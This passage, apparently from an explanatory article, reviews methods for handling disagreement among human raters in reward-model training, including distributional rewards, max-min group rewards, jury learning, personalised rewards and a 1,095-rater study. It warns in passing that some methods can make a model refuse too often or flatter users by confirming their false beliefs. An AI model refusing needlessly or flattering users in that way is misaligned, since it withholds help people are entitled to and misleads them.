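| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

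Both models that predicted a distribution did worse than the standard one until the researchers used the low end of the distribution. The better of the two then failed about half as often as the standard model. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect than a difference in values under one set.

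In the same models, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% for the combined data. A similar fall when a developer merges two datasets suggests that the raters were judging different things.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the version with fixed scores. It calculates the probability that answer A beats answer B by taking each possible rating of A, multiplying its probability by the probability that B gets a lower rating, and adding up the results. It reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks have one preferred answer per pair, so they do not show whether the predicted distributions match how raters actually disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, models of this general type did better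 than chance at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on, but were not reliable.

Judging answers by the low end of their ratings has a drawback too, because it gives a near-veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. A model trained this way may become bland or refuse too often.

### Rewards for groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward with one for each group and train the model to maximise:

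lowest average reward of any group − β × KL penalty

One paper proves that a single reward must serve some groups badly. The lower limit on a group's loss rises as its preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the ratings grows. In the paper's experiment, a constructed majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A small model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

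The max-min method can be used without knowing which group each rater belongs to. It finds groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning raters to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to its raters. However, the groups it finds may not deserve equal protection. Careless raters who always pick the longer answer are very consistent, so they could form a group of their own, and max-min would then protect their preference for length. Developers should therefore remove such raters first.

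Max-min depends on which group is worse off, but raters' comparisons of answers cannot establish this because only the gaps between a group's rewards matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, adding two points to all of the smaller group's rewards leaves those gaps unchanged but makes the larger group look worse off under every answer, so max-min chooses A. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, for example by setting each group's reward for the starting model's answers to 0, and that choice can change which answer max-min selects.

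A weighted sum of group rewards is less extreme than max-min. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min amounts to a weighted sum with the weights least favourable to the model. With fixed weights, B wins in the example unless one group has more than 90% of the weight. Max-min protects a group however small it is, so a group with 1% of the population and unusual demands could determine how the model treats everyone else.

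### Juries and personal rewards

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose explicitly whose opinions count. Their system was designed for detecting toxic comments online, and it works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater in the dataset would judge a new comment.
2. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
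3. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and predicts their judgements.
4. It averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median across the juries.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the original rater pool, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the system's decision on 14% of comments. A standard model's predictions of jurors' own ratings were off by an average of 1.05 points, and predicting each individual's ratings reduced that error to 0.62.

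Because the system predicts individuals, members of the same group can disagree, and the developer can see who dissented. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. But it needs information about each person's background and enough of their ratings to predict their opinions. A jury can't represent people missing from the dataset, and giving many seats to a group with few raters repeats the same few people's opinions. The result also depends on the format of the jury's judgements. In the example, a jury with equal seats gives B an average score of 0.9, but if its members only vote on pairs, every vote is a tie.

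Personal rewards add the user to the formula, so the same answer can have a different reward for each person:

reward = r(prompt, answer, user)

In the example, everyone gets an answer worth 1 to them, which no shared answer can match. Giving people different answers suits matters of taste such as length, where one user's choice doesn't make anyone else worse off. The system needs several ratings from each user or has to guess their preferences from similar people. Either way, it must store personal information.

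Personal rewards also increase the danger of flattery. If a user rewards answers that confirm a false belief, a personal reward model will learn that preference more precisely than a shared one, which combines the user's ratings with those of people who know better. Personal rewards also don't help when many people must share one answer, such as whether to remove a comment.

### An experiment with 1,095 raters

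In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several aggregation rules on real ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

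All the prompts concerned gender. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The answers were therefore much more provocative than those of an ordinary assistant.

Participants gave differing ratings in 85% of cases, counting even a 4 against a 5 as a difference. Three people choosing at random from a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time. The comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers report percentage changes in odds, which the last column converts into probabilities.

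| Quality | Comparison | Change in odds of a higher rating | Chance if the reference group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | −18% | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | −21% | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | +27% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, compared with liberals | +28% | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black, compared with white participants | +44% | 59% |
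| Sensitivity | Black, compared with white participants | +58% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | −41% | 37% |

The researchers tested 70 differences, and these seven were the clear ones. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one this strong, so most of the seven are probably real. But they are modest, and raters within each group disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, alpha within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44.

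Ali and colleagues then ran four training experiments on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with weakened or no safety limits. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether they showed emotional awareness. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

The first experiment trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'. These differences are direct evidence that the make-up of a rater pool affects the trained model. They do not show that one group's ratings are better, because the emotional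 awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini and no members of the groups judged the trained models.

In the second experiment, using five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. Merging the ratings into three categories lowered it by 0.225, and merging them into two lowered it by 0.198. The two-category version also had less data because it dropped all neutral ratings.

The third experiment compared aggregation rules. Its best-known result is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did.

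| Rule | Change in toxicity score | Approximate number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | 260 |

The researchers do not report holding dataset size equal, so the dataset that kept every rating had about three times as many labels as the one that used majority voting. The dataset that required full agreement had so few labels that its poor result is unsurprising.

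The number of labels can't fully explain the results, because averaging used no more labels than majority voting and did almost as well as keeping every rating. With about three raters and five categories, raters often all choose different categories. The study broke these ties at random, so the "majority" label in those cases was one person's rating. This probably explains why majority voting barely beat using a single rater.

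Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that inclusive methods improve safety. But averaging, which also removes disagreement from the labels, performed about as well as keeping each rating separate. The result is therefore better evidence for using all the ratings than for preserving minority views. The experiment also measured toxicity with one AI grader, which applies a single standard, so it did not test whether more groups were satisfied.

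The fourth experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, which generates several answers and rewards those that score above their average, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. The 0.159 reduction in toxicity was about a third smaller than the 0.243 reduction from training on toxicity alone. Emotional awareness rose by about the same amount with or without toxicity ratings.

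The findings may not apply to large commercial models, which start out much less toxic, or to topics other than gender. The sample also included few conservatives or older people.

### When several answers are acceptable

A developer can learn more about compromises by instead asking raters whether each answer is acceptable. In the example, everyone would approve B, 60% would approve A, and 40% would approve C.

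*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this format with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority approval, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

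The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved answers mainly shows that participants were willing to accept most answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, the share of prompts would still have been about 80%. The written reasons are better evidence that participants had sensible grounds for accepting answers, but the published examples are only a selection.

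The sample is also very small. The researchers selected 44 people, but only 20 remained in the final data, and 15 of them were women. With three raters per prompt, one changed vote can create or remove a majority. Chua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

A standard reward model scores every answer, so it gives similar rewards to two answers that raters like equally. When raters must choose between two acceptable answers, however, later training can amplify a slight preference until the model rarely gives the other answer. Adding a question to each comparison about whether each answer is acceptable would show when both are, though it would take raters a little more time.

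### Which disagreements deserve to survive

Supporters of pluralism argue that some disagreements have no correct resolution. Gordon and colleagues think that clearer instructions and discussion can settle some disputes about online comments, but not disputes over what counts as harassment. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance) when the test also counted raters outside the majority. High accuracy against majority labels can therefore hide how often a system disagrees with the other raters.

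This argument is strong for humour, tone and contested moral questions, but much weaker for facts. A wrong drug dose is still wrong if 40% of raters approve it. Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident answers, so preserving all their votes would also preserve their mistakes. Max-min would be even worse if one group shared a false belief, since the model would have to keep that group satisfied.

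Safety can also require the same answer for every user, because the person asking may not be the person who gets hurt. Someone who wants help poisoning a neighbour will rate a refusal badly, and the neighbour gives no rating. A fixed limit makes more sense in such cases than a reward personalised to each user or a compromise between raters.

It is hard to decide which questions belong in these categories. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so a question that seems to have one correct date may need an answer that explains both. Experts also disagree about safety, as the three psychiatrists did, and each can call their own standard the safe one. A developer who labels such a question "safety" and lets one expert panel decide it settles the dispute in that panel's favour.

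Asking raters to judge fact and taste separately, as in the eviction example, avoids some of these disputes. If each rater casts only a single vote on the whole reply, no aggregation rule can separate disagreements about fact from disagreements about taste.

Even when a model clearly should reflect many views, someone has to decide whose view prevails when they conflict. Majority voting favours the largest group, and averaging favours people who feel strongly or use the ends of the scale. Max-min methods, which maximise the reward of the worst-off group, depend on how the developer divides people into groups, so grouping by age could produce a different model from grouping by religion. Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy favours those who agree with the majority. Rewards personalised to each user favour that user over other people the answer affects.

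Juries make it visible whose opinions count, but the choice may still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues describe the benefits for a well-intentioned developer, but someone else could fill the jury with people who share their own opinions. Publishing the jury's composition would at least let outsiders object to it. A developer who uses the standard method has also made a choice, because the reward depends on who happened to be in the rater pool and which answers they compared.
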